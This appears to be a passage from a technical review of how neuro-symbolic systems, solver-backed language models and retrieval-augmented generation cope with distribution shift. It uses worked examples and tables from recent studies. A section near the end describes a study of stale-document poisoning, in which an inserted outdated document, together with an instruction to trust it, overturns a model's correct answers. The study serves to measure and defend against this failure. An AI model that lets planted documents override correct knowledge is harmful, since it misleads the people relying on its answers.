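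Other remedies try to make a system uncertain about symbols that its training didn't determine. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes two. BEARS trains several symbol readers and pushes them to differ, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. NeSy-DM uses a diffusion model, which can represent how the label for one image depends on the label for another. A car could use such a warning to slow down when its detections are uncertain, although the warning wouldn't show which reading is right.

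*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes finding an effective remedy that needs little labelling as an open problem. One possible answer is to read the symbols with a pretrained model, which has already learned what a word such as "pedestrian" means. The model can still misread the picture, but it is not trained on the task's answers, so it is not rewarded for misreading.

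### Inputs that are harder to decode

Written rules can also help by reducing what a network has to learn. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* using NeSySy, a program that generates artificial tasks. Each input is a list of numbers, which a hidden neural network converts into true-or-false symbols. A logical formula then determines the answer from the symbols. DeepProbLog has the formula and learns only from the answers, while a plain network has to learn the whole relation between inputs and answers.

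Adding layers to the hidden network makes the symbols harder to decode. As Buleshnyi and colleagues added layers, the plain network got worse and DeepProbLog hardly changed. However, DeepProbLog's advantage was largest when the learning networks were small and nearly disappeared when they were deeper. The two also did about equally well when the formula was very loose or very strict.

For each level of difficulty, the researchers trained both systems on tasks of that level and tested them on more of the same. Because the training and test distributions matched, the results are not evidence that DeepProbLog would cope if the relation between numbers and symbols became more complicated after training.

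Another NeSySy experiment tested how best to use the formula when the training examples included the correct symbols. In the hardest setting, a plain network broke the formula in 10.5% of cases. Using a solver to replace each illegal output with the nearest legal one raised accuracy by 3.9 points. A network that predicted the symbols one after another, without access to the formula, raised accuracy by 7.5 points and broke the formula in only 1.1% of cases. The nearest legal output is often still wrong, whereas a network that learns how the symbols depend on one another can avoid making some of the mistakes.

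### Whether correct symbols are enough

In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) ask whether a network that has learned the right symbols can reason with new combinations of them. Their systems build on Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical rules into a score for how closely an answer satisfies them, so that ordinary training can improve the score.

The baseline maps a picture of a puzzle to a complete solution in one step. The new system, iLTN, keeps a table of probabilities for the symbol in each cell. It repeatedly adjusts the table to better satisfy the rules, provisionally assigns likely symbols and continues from there. During training, it receives feedback on the table after every round.

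| New combination | Training | Test | One step | iLTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols | Clues from 0 to 4 | Clues from 5 to 9 | 8% | 62% |
| New rules | Sudoku | KenKen, which adds arithmetic | 22% | 52% |
| Longer chains of reasoning | Easier puzzles | Hard puzzles | 4% | 36% |

Both systems recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on. Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective as well as correct symbols. They also gave a version of iLTN the correct symbols from the start and trained it only to reason. On average, it solved 8 fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full system. They suggest that learning from imperfect readings made the full system's reasoning more robust, much as noise during training helped the neural cellular automata on Sudoku.

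The comparison between iLTN and the baseline is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that repeated steps help a network reason, which results from the other Sudoku networks also suggest. The baseline also trained on complete solutions, so it was more than a symbol recogniser. It differed from iLTN in taking one step instead of many and receiving no feedback along the way.

Neither system used an exact solver, which would need only correct symbols, complete rules and enough time to find the right answer. The conclusion therefore applies only to networks that have to approximate the reasoning.

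The test with new digits differs because neither network could name the digits 5 to 9, so a solver would have received the wrong symbols. According to Shahid and Rothe, iLTN still placed images of different new digits in separate groups, which let it apply the rule that digits in a row must differ. It is unclear how a puzzle can count as solved if the system can't name its digits. If the score required only that the rules hold, iLTN may have found the right pattern without the right numbers.

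## Language models that write constraints for a solver

Kong and colleagues' case for explicit rules covers tasks in which somebody can state the constraints. A language model can also state them, by translating a problem described in ordinary language into variables and constraints that a solver uses to find the answer. Such a system can handle a new kind of problem without an engineer, but an unusual description can cause errors in the rules as well as in the data.

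Most tests of this method use larger problems, and few use unfamiliar ones. Extra size mainly makes the search harder, which a solver handles well. Unfamiliar wording or constraints make the translation harder, and the solver can't help with that.

### A workshop with one saw and one paint booth

Suppose a table needs 3 hours at the saw and then 2 hours in the paint booth, and a cabinet needs 2 hours at the saw and then 4 in the booth. The saw and the booth can each take only one piece at a time. The owner asks for the schedule that finishes earliest.

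The language model introduces a start time for each operation: T₁ and T₂ for the table at the saw and in the booth, and C₁ and C₂ for the cabinet. F is the time when everything is finished. It then writes these constraints:

- Each piece goes to the saw first: T₂ ≥ T₁ + 3 and C₂ ≥ C₁ + 2.
- The saw takes one piece at a time: C₁ ≥ T₁ + 3 or T₁ ≥ C₁ + 2.
- The booth takes one piece at a time: C₂ ≥ T₂ + 2 or T₂ ≥ C₂ + 4.
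- F comes after both pieces are painted: F ≥ T₂ + 2 and F ≥ C₂ + 4.

The solver looks for the smallest possible F. In the schedule it finds, work on the cabinet starts at hour 0, the cabinet is painted from hour 2 to hour 6, and the table is painted from hour 6 to hour 8. No schedule can finish before hour 8, because the two pieces need the booth for 6 hours in total and neither can reach it before hour 2.

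If the model omits the constraint on the booth, the solver returns a 7-hour schedule in which both pieces are in the booth between hours 5 and 6. The solver has proved that 7 hours is the minimum for the problem it received. A checker that uses the same constraints would accept the schedule, so this is a silent failure.

If the constraint on the saw is missing, the minimum is still 8 hours, because the booth is the bottleneck, but the schedule may have both pieces at the saw at hour 0. A test that compares only finishing times would count this as correct. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a language model could reach exactly the right value with only half of the required constraints.

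### Larger problems of a familiar kind

*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with problem size on ten classes of problem. These include job-shop scheduling (the workshop is a tiny example) and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A program generated ten instances of each class at each size and computed the best possible value for each. An answer counted as correct if its value was within 0.1% of the optimum.

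The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, two large models from late 2025. Each model either worked out the answer in text or wrote a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver. As the problems grew, both models' accuracy fell sharply when they worked in text, but held steady or fell slightly when they used the solver. In a middle condition, the model could run Python code but not call a solver. The table below gives DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on three of the problem classes.

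| Problem | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Text | 58.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| | Python, no solver | 85.0% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| | Solver | 91.7% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Knapsack | Text | 89.2% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| | Python, no solver | 87.7% | 83.3% | 78.6% |
| | Solver | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Network flow | Text | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Python, no solver | 90.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
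| | Solver | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model's written reasoning partly explains the collapse on the travelling salesman problem. With four cities there are three possible round trips, and DeepSeek-V3.2 listed them all. With eight there are 2,520, and it switched to picking the nearest unvisited city at each step and then adjusting the route. In the hardest group, 64% of its answers were valid round trips, on average about 12% longer than the shortest possible. Someone who needs only a reasonable route could use many of these, so the 2% score makes the decline look worse than it is.

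Chen and colleagues designed the middle condition to test whether arithmetic was the only problem. But the code could do more than arithmetic, because the model could use a Python library that lists every possible ordering of the cities. Without a solver, code raised accuracy on the hardest group from 2% to 44%, so doing the search and calculation in text accounts for much of the loss. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the model losing track of how the constraints fit together. Some of the programs may also have been too slow, since the number of round trips grows very quickly with the number of cities.

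These results cover changes in problem size and provide little evidence about unfamiliar problems. A round trip through 20 cities needs the same textbook constraints as one through 5, and the solver program differs mainly in its table of distances. The model therefore has nearly the same translation to do at every size.

We also can't tell how many of the solver method's failures were silent. Chen and colleagues report that 86.4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's travelling salesman programs ran, and that 88% to 98.3% of its answers were valid round trips, depending on the difficulty. The two figures can't describe the same set of runs, because a program that doesn't run gives no answer.

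A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did better on small problems when it reasoned in text than when it used the solver. Only 23% of its travelling salesman and knapsack programs ran. Chen and colleagues then trained it further, using the solver's results as the reward, and the solver method did better at every problem size. So a solver helps only a model that can write in the solver's language. A crash is at least easy to detect, and a system could then go back to reasoning in text.

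The two large models also scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher with the solver on three public collections of optimisation problems. Peran and colleagues warn that 15% to 54% of the reference answers in such collections are wrong, so these differences are only approximate. Chen and colleagues' results for these collections may also contain an error, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 4-billion-parameter model have identical text scores on two of the three.

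### When every constraint is a new sentence

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often did worse when they wrote a program than when they reasoned in text. The study tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on finding a slot that is free in several calendars, planning a trip, planning a day of meetings and solving logic puzzles. The models wrote either ordinary Python or code for the solver Z3, and could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no answer.

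Reasoning in text did better in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. (The paper's separate counts for reasoning models and ordinary models add up to 16.) Models still did worse on larger problems when they wrote programs. In 10 of 12 combinations, accuracy with Python on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the 20% with the fewest.

This seems to contradict the results of Chen and colleagues because "larger" means different things in the two studies. A larger problem in OPT-Engine mostly has more numbers in a table. In a meeting-planning problem, each new friend adds a place, a time window and a minimum meeting length, all of which the model has to interpret. Small error rates compound, as with the 30 clues of a photographed Sudoku, so a longer text can make the solver method less accurate even if every sentence is of a familiar kind.

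Amonkar and colleagues examined programs that ran but had the wrong meaning, and found that 95% of Qwen3-32B's errors were badly written constraints. In one case, the model treated the start of a busy period as its end. The solver can't detect such a mistake because both times are valid numbers.

Sometimes the models also did the solver's job. DeepSeek-R1 often worked out a full answer before writing any code, and some of its programs then contained only that answer, with no constraints and no search. Such a program has none of a solver's advantages. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) studied this behaviour in three reasoning models and found it more often when they wrote Python than when they wrote for Z3 or in PDDL, a language for planning problems. On meeting-planning problems, the amount of text the models devoted to solving nearly tripled from the smallest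 problems to the largest. The work of translation can therefore grow with the difficulty of the search, which the solver was supposed to handle.

### One program for every size

A test can keep instance size from affecting the translation by having the model write one program per problem and supplying the numbers only when the program runs. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with CP-SynC-XL, a collection of 100 problems and 4,577 instances. A larger instance then takes longer to solve but does not need a new translation.

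The models wrote each program as a complete search in plain Python, as constraints in Python for the solver OR-Tools, or as constraints in MiniZinc, a language designed for constraints, for the same solver. Each program had 256 seconds per instance. The results below are for GPT-5.3-Codex when the researchers asked only for a correct program. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the reported shares of correct and delivered answers.

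| | Plain Python | OR-Tools | MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Wrong | 14.7% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| No answer | 21.9% | 21.4% | 43.5% |
| Fidelity | 81.2% | 89.3% | 92.4% |

OR-Tools was better than plain Python in every row. If abstentions do no harm, MiniZinc is better than OR-Tools only if a wrong answer does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also solved the most instances with OR-Tools and had the highest fidelity with MiniZinc.

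GPT-5.3-Codex solved the fewest instances with MiniZinc, even though the MiniZinc and OR-Tools programs used the same solver, so the solver can't be the reason. Wang and colleagues think the models are less fluent in MiniZinc. They explain MiniZinc's high fidelity by the number of checks an answer has to pass. A plain Python program can return anything. An OR-Tools answer has to satisfy the constraints the model wrote, and a MiniZinc program must also pass strict checks on its form before the solver starts.

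The high fidelity may also be due to selection. If the MiniZinc programs failed mostly on the harder problems, the ones they answered would be easier, and the other methods may also have made few mistakes on those. The fidelity figures don't control for this. Comparing the three methods only on instances that all of them answered would show how much the extra checks contribute.

Size and translation errors had different effects in this test. When a program gave no answer, it had usually run out of time, a visible failure. When a solver-backed program gave a wrong answer, its constraints usually allowed something that the problem did not. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the 12 problems where OR-Tools programs gave the most wrong answers, and found a mistranslation in every one.

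| What went wrong | Share of the cases |
|---|---|
| The model dropped one or two constraints from a long description | 38% |
| The program and the verifier interpreted the output format differently | 36% |
| The model wrote the constraints of a better-known problem | 16% |
| The model misread a special value, such as a zero that stands for something else | 10% |

Errors in the third row are the clearest sign that the models relied on familiar patterns. In the travelling purchaser problem, for example, a buyer must collect a list of goods and can skip markets that aren't needed. Some programs forced the buyer to visit every market, as in the travelling salesman problem. The models made a similar mistake with the altered riddles, answering the well-known versions instead. In the second row, some answers may have been right but written in a form that the verifier misread, in which case the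 true fidelity is somewhat higher.

One mistranslation can spoil dozens of instances of the same problem, so the effective sample size is closer to 100 problems than to 4,577 instances. A difference of a few points between two methods could be due to a handful of programs.

### Asking for a faster program

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that also asked for an efficient program and suggested standard techniques. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only small gains and losses. DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse. With OR-Tools, its correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5% and its fidelity from 83.9% to 67.8%. The median gains in speed were only 3% to 12%, and many instances took longer.

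The workshop example shows how such advice causes errors. Suppose the model adds the rule "start with the table, because it needs the saw for longest" to shorten the search. The solver then proves that 9 hours is the best possible, although the true minimum is 8. If the model instead adds the limit F ≤ 7 without proof, the solver reports that no solution exists, which makes the failure visible, unlike in the first case.

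Wang and colleagues found limits of this kind among the errors in the code. On problems where the programs contained such limits, GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell by 6.7, because GPT-5.3-Codex's limits were usually true. Some plain Python programs replaced a complete search with an approximate one. The researchers recommend that language models only state the problem, and that someone separately check any shortcut the models add to the search.

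### Finding a missing constraint

Error messages help with few of the failures. Peran and colleagues cite an estimate that only 21% to 31% are coding errors, which a crash would reveal, while the rest come from programs that run normally but describe the wrong problem. They report an extreme case from tests of a method called ReLoop on retail problems with many interacting constraints. The solver found an answer for 91.1% of the programs DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% of its programs stated the problem correctly. The same model got at least 80% right with a solver on the three textbook problems in the first table, so high accuracy on those is a poor guide to how well it will translate an unusual combination of constraints.

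ReLoop looks for missing constraints by changing the numbers they should use. If the best value doesn't change, the constraint is probably missing. In the workshop, we could change the number of pieces that fit in the booth from one to two. A correct program's answer falls from 8 hours to 7, while the faulty program gives 7 both times. But if we do the same for the saw, even a correct program gives 8 hours both times, because the saw isn't the bottleneck. The test can therefore raise a false alarm about a constraint that is present but doesn't affect the best value. ReLoop raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus, so most were still wrong.

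### The same problem in everyday words

A better test of unfamiliarity keeps the instance fixed and changes only the description. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, did this with three classic problems. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points have different colours. In one everyday version, the points are friends, the links are former couples, and the task is to plan as few birthday parties as possible without inviting exes to the same one.

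This table shows how often GPT-4o found the best answer, averaged over three everyday versions of each problem.

| Problem | Text, textbook wording | Text, everyday wording | Solver, textbook wording | Solver, everyday wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Knapsack | 48.0% | 46.2% | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| Travelling salesman | 31.3% | 29.6% | 86.0% | 48.9% |
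| Average | 46.7% | 43.3% | 77.1% | 47.6% |

With textbook wording, the solver method was on average 30 points more accurate than reasoning in text. With everyday wording, its lead was only 4 points, because it lost 30 points and reasoning in text lost 3. The solver received the same numbers in both versions whenever the translation was right, so the loss must come from the translation. Although the solver method remained more accurate, its larger loss is a counterexample to the claim that adding a solver makes a system lose less accuracy under distribution shift.

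On graph colouring, a simple fixed procedure, which colours the most connected points first, found the best answer in 98% of cases, so hard instances don't explain the low score there either. The solver method also got worse as the networks grew, and solved fewer than 5% of those with 12 or 15 points. The model has to copy every link into its program, so in this task a larger network does mean more to translate.

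Duchnowski and colleagues also inverted the rules. In inverted colouring, points that are not linked must have different colours. They changed the networks to match, so the best answers stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 1.3% when the model answered in text, and from 56.0% to 14.7% when it used the solver. In the inverted travelling salesman problem, where the goal is the longest trip instead of the shortest, accuracy with the solver fell only from 86.0% to 75.3%. That inversion is easy to express in a program, which only has to maximise the length of the trip instead of minimising it.

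GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle everyday wording better. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B showed no systematic loss of accuracy on the reworded problems, but still lost more than 20 points in some cases. Chen and colleagues found that more complicated wording made no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.1. But their versions of the travelling salesman problem described a delivery service, a routing task and a "canonical TSP instance", all easy to recognise. These versions tested whether the models can cope with technical language, which is different from recognising a familiar problem in disguise.

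Chen and colleagues made the problems less familiar by adding constraints. In one version of the knapsack problem, the hiker must take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and taking item 3 reduces the backpack's capacity by 2 kilograms. Let xᵢ be 1 if the hiker takes item i and 0 otherwise, and let C be the normal capacity. The model only has to write x₁ + x₂ = 1 and replace C with C − 2x₃, which makes the problem hardly any harder for the solver. Accuracy still fell considerably, both when the models worked in text and when they used the solver. Some programs left out constraints, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the models rely on textbook versions common in their training data.

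That explanation is plausible, but the additions may also have been ambiguous. The new travelling salesman constraints refer to "city 0" and "city 1", while the problem's standard text names its cities with letters. A model that took city 1 to be the first city would write the wrong constraint for a reason unrelated to unfamiliarity. It would also help to know whether a familiar extra constraint lowers accuracy as much as an unusual one.

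### Irrelevant and counterfactual statements

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, compared formal translation with informal reasoning on questions about whether a conclusion logically follows from a short text. In the formal method, the language model translated the text into logic and a theorem prover, a kind of solver, worked out the answer. They tested seven small or medium-sized models from 2024.

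The first test put irrelevant sentences before the text. Average accuracy with informal reasoning barely changed, staying at 73% to 74%. The formal method did about equally well on the original questions but lost between 4 and 11 points with the added sentences. Facts from Wikipedia did little harm. Sentences that sounded like logic, such as "All dresses are clothes" or "True is not false", did more because the models tried to translate them too. When the extra sentences came from a collection of logic problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with formal translation fell from 84% to 73%, while its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning in text stayed at about 80%.

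However, the scoring does not reflect one advantage of translation, which is that many of its failures can be detected. The formal method lost more accuracy than informal reasoning, but the errors caused by irrelevant sentences were mostly formulas that the prover couldn't read. Hoppe and colleagues replaced each missing answer with a random guess, whereas a real system could report the failure. When the formulas were readable, the formal method was more accurate than informal reasoning under most kinds of noise.

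When models received feedback and were asked to repair formulas that the solver could not parse, they made fewer syntax errors, but their accuracy did not consistently rise. Many of the repaired formulas therefore probably had the wrong meaning. Repeatedly revising a program until it runs can replace an error message with a wrong answer and no warning. In Amonkar and colleagues' experiments, however, revisions often raised accuracy, so the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

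Hoppe and colleagues also inserted negations that contradicted common sense, such as "all men are immortal". Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average for both methods. In the formal method, the number of unreadable formulas did not rise, so the prover did not flag the extra errors. The model that writes the formulas has common-sense knowledge about mortality that the prover lacks.

The size of that drop is uncertain because the two sets of questions also differ in how often the correct answer was "no", which was about 65% of the time in the original set but only half the time in the counterfactual one. A model that tended to answer "no" would do worse on the counterfactual set even if the counterfactual statements had no effect. The researchers could have checked this by testing the unaltered versions of the same questions.

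### Planning with renamed actions

Planning problems offer a cleaner way to change the wording. A planning problem lists the possible actions and what each one requires and changes, and the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Replacing every name with a random string changes neither the problem's size nor its solutions. Renaming can't affect a classical planner, a solver for such problems, because the planner uses names only as labels.

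In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 newly generated problems of this kind from eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The problems were already in PDDL, so the models didn't have to translate them, but they had to search for a plan themselves without running code. A checker verified every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved, including Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

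| | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The stronger models lost a smaller share of their solutions. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss may be due to chance, because it solved more package delivery problems with random names (34) than with meaningful ones (30).

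Despite the random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight domains in its reasoning from their structure alone. One, for example, was the box-pushing game Sokoban. Recognition doesn't seem to explain how well the model performed after renaming, since it lost a total of 7 solutions across the four domains it identified and 7 across the other four. If it had been recalling how to solve the domains it identified, we might expect it to have lost fewer solutions on them.

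There were also large differences between domains that the total scores don't show. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, while the planner solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45, while the planner solved 31. The planner ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed far more computing power and energy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate when the names were random, and it also wrote much longer reasoning.

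The planner's perfect stability under renaming is weak evidence about whole systems that start from ordinary language. Somebody had already written the actions and their effects correctly, and renaming cannot introduce an error into them. If a language model wrote them from a description, unfamiliar names could cause mistakes, and the planner would apply the incorrect definitions as written.

The effect of renaming also depends on what the language model writes. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), models wrote either a policy, which is a program that picks each action directly, or a value function, which guides a search by estimating how promising a situation is. Random names made the policies significantly worse in two domains but did not harm the value functions. This fits the theoretical point that a learned component is safest when it only determines where a solver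 searches first.

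## Language models grounded in retrieved documents

People call a language model "grounded" in two senses. In one, explicit rules restrict its answers, as when a solver computes them. In the other, the model bases its answers on documents that the system looks up for each question. This second method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, and chatbots that search the web use a version of it. It is attractive under distribution shift because an operator can replace the documents without retraining the model.

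### From a question to an answer

Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about its travel policy. Software first splits the policy documents into short passages and indexes them for fast search. When an employee asks how much a hotel may cost, a search program called a retriever scores the passages against the question and returns the best few. The language model receives the question with these passages and writes an answer, often with a citation. If the company raises the hotel limit from $150 to $180, which is a concept shift, somebody only has to replace one document.

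If the answer is wrong, at least one of the steps must have failed, so

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(no correct document in the store) + P(search misses it) + P(model misuses it).

Replacing documents reduces only the errors that come from the documents themselves. Most current retrievers are learned predictors, and so is the language model, so unfamiliar questions or documents can still make the system retrieve the wrong text or give an answer that the text doesn't support. A sound solver has no equivalent of this last error, because it can't return an answer that violates its specification.

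### Facts that changed after training

*TiEBe* (2025) tested language models on notable world events. Their accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, around the time their training data ended. Most models also declined to answer more often about these later events, so some of the lost accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers. According to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), earlier work found a similar decline on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, with models often giving the old answer.

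The size of this loss depends on how the questions are made. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline across eight models on questions that a language model wrote about scientific papers, but it did find one when the models had to fill in missing words from the same papers. Perhaps language models tend to write questions that can be answered from general knowledge.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) directly tested replacing the documents. The researchers listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between two copies of Wikipedia, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" This table shows how often the system answered correctly with each copy.

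| Copy of Wikipedia | Leaders of 2016 | Leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model was the same throughout, so the 64-point difference on the 2018 leaders came entirely from the documents. But each copy was from a single date, so the model rarely had to choose between an old document and a new one.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested language models on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. The models had to judge whether a claim was accurate, but could reply that they could not verify it. Half the claims gave the old value and half the current one. In the controlled version, every model received the same ten search results for a given fact, which always included a page with the current value.

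| Model | Without search: right | Without search: wrong | With search: right | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 104 | 90 | 361 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 184 | 153 | 387 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 123 | 394 | 29 |
| gemma-4-31b | 118 | 140 | 271 | 80 |
| qwen3-8b | 129 | 92 | 303 | 52 |

Fidelity was close to the 50% expected from guessing without search, and rose to between 77% and 94% with it. There were about 445 claims, so the models presumably abstained on most of those missing from the table. Search therefore led them to answer many more questions while giving fewer wrong answers.

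Even with search, the models did worse on changed facts, answering 86% to 95% of those questions correctly, compared with 97% to 100% for unchanged facts. This comparison is approximate because the two sets cover a different mix of subjects. The researchers also had to insert the correct page into 62 of the 223 lists of results, which made the search step easier than usual. But Luna did no worse with its own live web search, where it was right on 97.5% of the claims it judged.

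### Searching unfamiliar subjects

The standard retriever without any training is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f(t)(k + 1) / [f(t) + k(1 − b + bL)].

The sum runs over the words t in the question. f(t) is how often the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and IDF(t) is larger for words that are rare in the collection. With the common settings k = 0.9 and b = 0.4, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count only about 1.7 times as much as one. When the collection changes, the word counts have to be updated, but BM25 needs no retraining. It can't match "car" with "automobile". BM25 ranks documents by a fixed rule and doesn't set conditions that an answer must satisfy.

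A typical learned retriever uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. It can match texts that share no words if the network learned the connection in training. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such retrievers handle new subjects. Most had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, and the test used 18 other collections, on subjects including biomedicine and finance. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

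| Retriever | Score on MS MARCO | Other collections, relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | |
| SPARTA | 0.351 | −20.3% |
| ANCE | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| BM25, with a learned model reordering its results | 0.413 | +11% |

TAS-B scored 79% higher than BM25 on familiar searches and slightly lower on unfamiliar ones. Part of this reversal comes from how people labelled the collections. Annotators usually judge only documents that an earlier search found, and all others count as irrelevant. Those earlier searches often relied on matching words, which favours BM25 because it also matches words. When Thakur and colleagues judged previously unjudged documents in a COVID-19 collection, the score of ANCE, a learned retriever like TAS-B, rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668.

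Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, compared 33 retrievers on 14 of the BEIR collections. BM25 scored 0.427 and the best learned retriever, NV-Embed-v2, scored 0.612. Seven others scored below BM25, most of them older designs. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) still describes learned retrievers as consistently worse than BM25 on new subjects, but its evidence is the 2021 study.

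However, *DRAMA* (2025) points out that many recent retrievers train on data from the BEIR tasks themselves, so these collections are no longer new to them. This can't explain the whole improvement, because *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Dense Retrieval with Query Likelihood Modeling* (2025) found that retrievers built on large language models beat BM25 on BEIR after training for search only on MS MARCO. Their much broader pretraining is a likely reason, as it was for the image models that coped with unusual distortions.

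The lead of learned retrievers over BM25 also depends on the documents. In *RARE* (2026), the first ten results of an OpenAI retriever contained 93% of the required information on general Wikipedia questions, compared with 65% for BM25. On financial, legal and patent documents, its lead shrank from 28 points to between 6 and 12. These documents closely resemble one another, which makes the right one harder to find, so unfamiliar subject matter may not explain the smaller lead. Similarly, *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) describes an artificial task on which BM25 is nearly perfect and single-vector learned retrievers fail. Training these retrievers on similar examples hardly helped, so the failure comes from their design rather than from distribution shift.

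In at least one test, changes over time hurt BM25, a fixed formula, more than learned retrievers. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, ran the same 203 programming questions on files from October 2024 and October 2025. The questions concerned LangChain, a software library whose own collection of files shrank by two-thirds during that year. Nearly all the facts needed for the answers were still available, though often in another project's files. The first 20 results from BM25 covered 57.6% of these facts in 2024 and 48.9% in 2025. For the 13 learned retrievers, coverage fell by only 0.3 points on average and by 3.9 points at worst. BM25 may have lost exact matches when the material moved to projects that used different names. A fixed formula therefore doesn't always degrade more gracefully, although the newer files may not have differed much from what recently trained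 retrievers had already seen.

Operators can combine keyword search with learned retrieval. *FreshStack* (2025) tested BM25, a keyword method, and three learned retrievers on five recent programming topics. On every topic, the documents ranked highest by the sum of the four scores covered more of the needed facts than any single retriever's results, by about 3 to 9 percentage points.

### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

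A retrieved document can also make a model's answer worse. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance was correct and then changed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a long-standing doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, added one outdated document, and counted how often the answer was no longer correct.

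When the prompt supplied the outdated document and its year, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. With this instruction, losses across four models and four fields ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine. These higher figures partly measure compliance with the instruction. The 30% and 37% figures are a better guide to ordinary use, but they are uncertain because each is based on only about 50 questions. The documents were also a single sentence long, and a real search would usually return several sources.

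Ahmed and colleagues report that models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. If these trials used the same questions, the documents only confirmed answers that the models already gave, so the result doesn't show that documents would correct a model's wrong answer. However, work summarised in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that supplied text influences models' answers least on facts that change over time, where retrieval is most needed.

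Measurements of how often models follow a document over their learned answer vary widely, partly because the documents differ. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares an experiment in which models kept their learned answer 47% of the time with another in which they followed the document 96% of the time. The first replaced a name in an existing passage, while the second used fluent text written to support the new answer. Results also depend on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same passage can help when the model should answer from the text but hurt when it should rely on what it learned in training.

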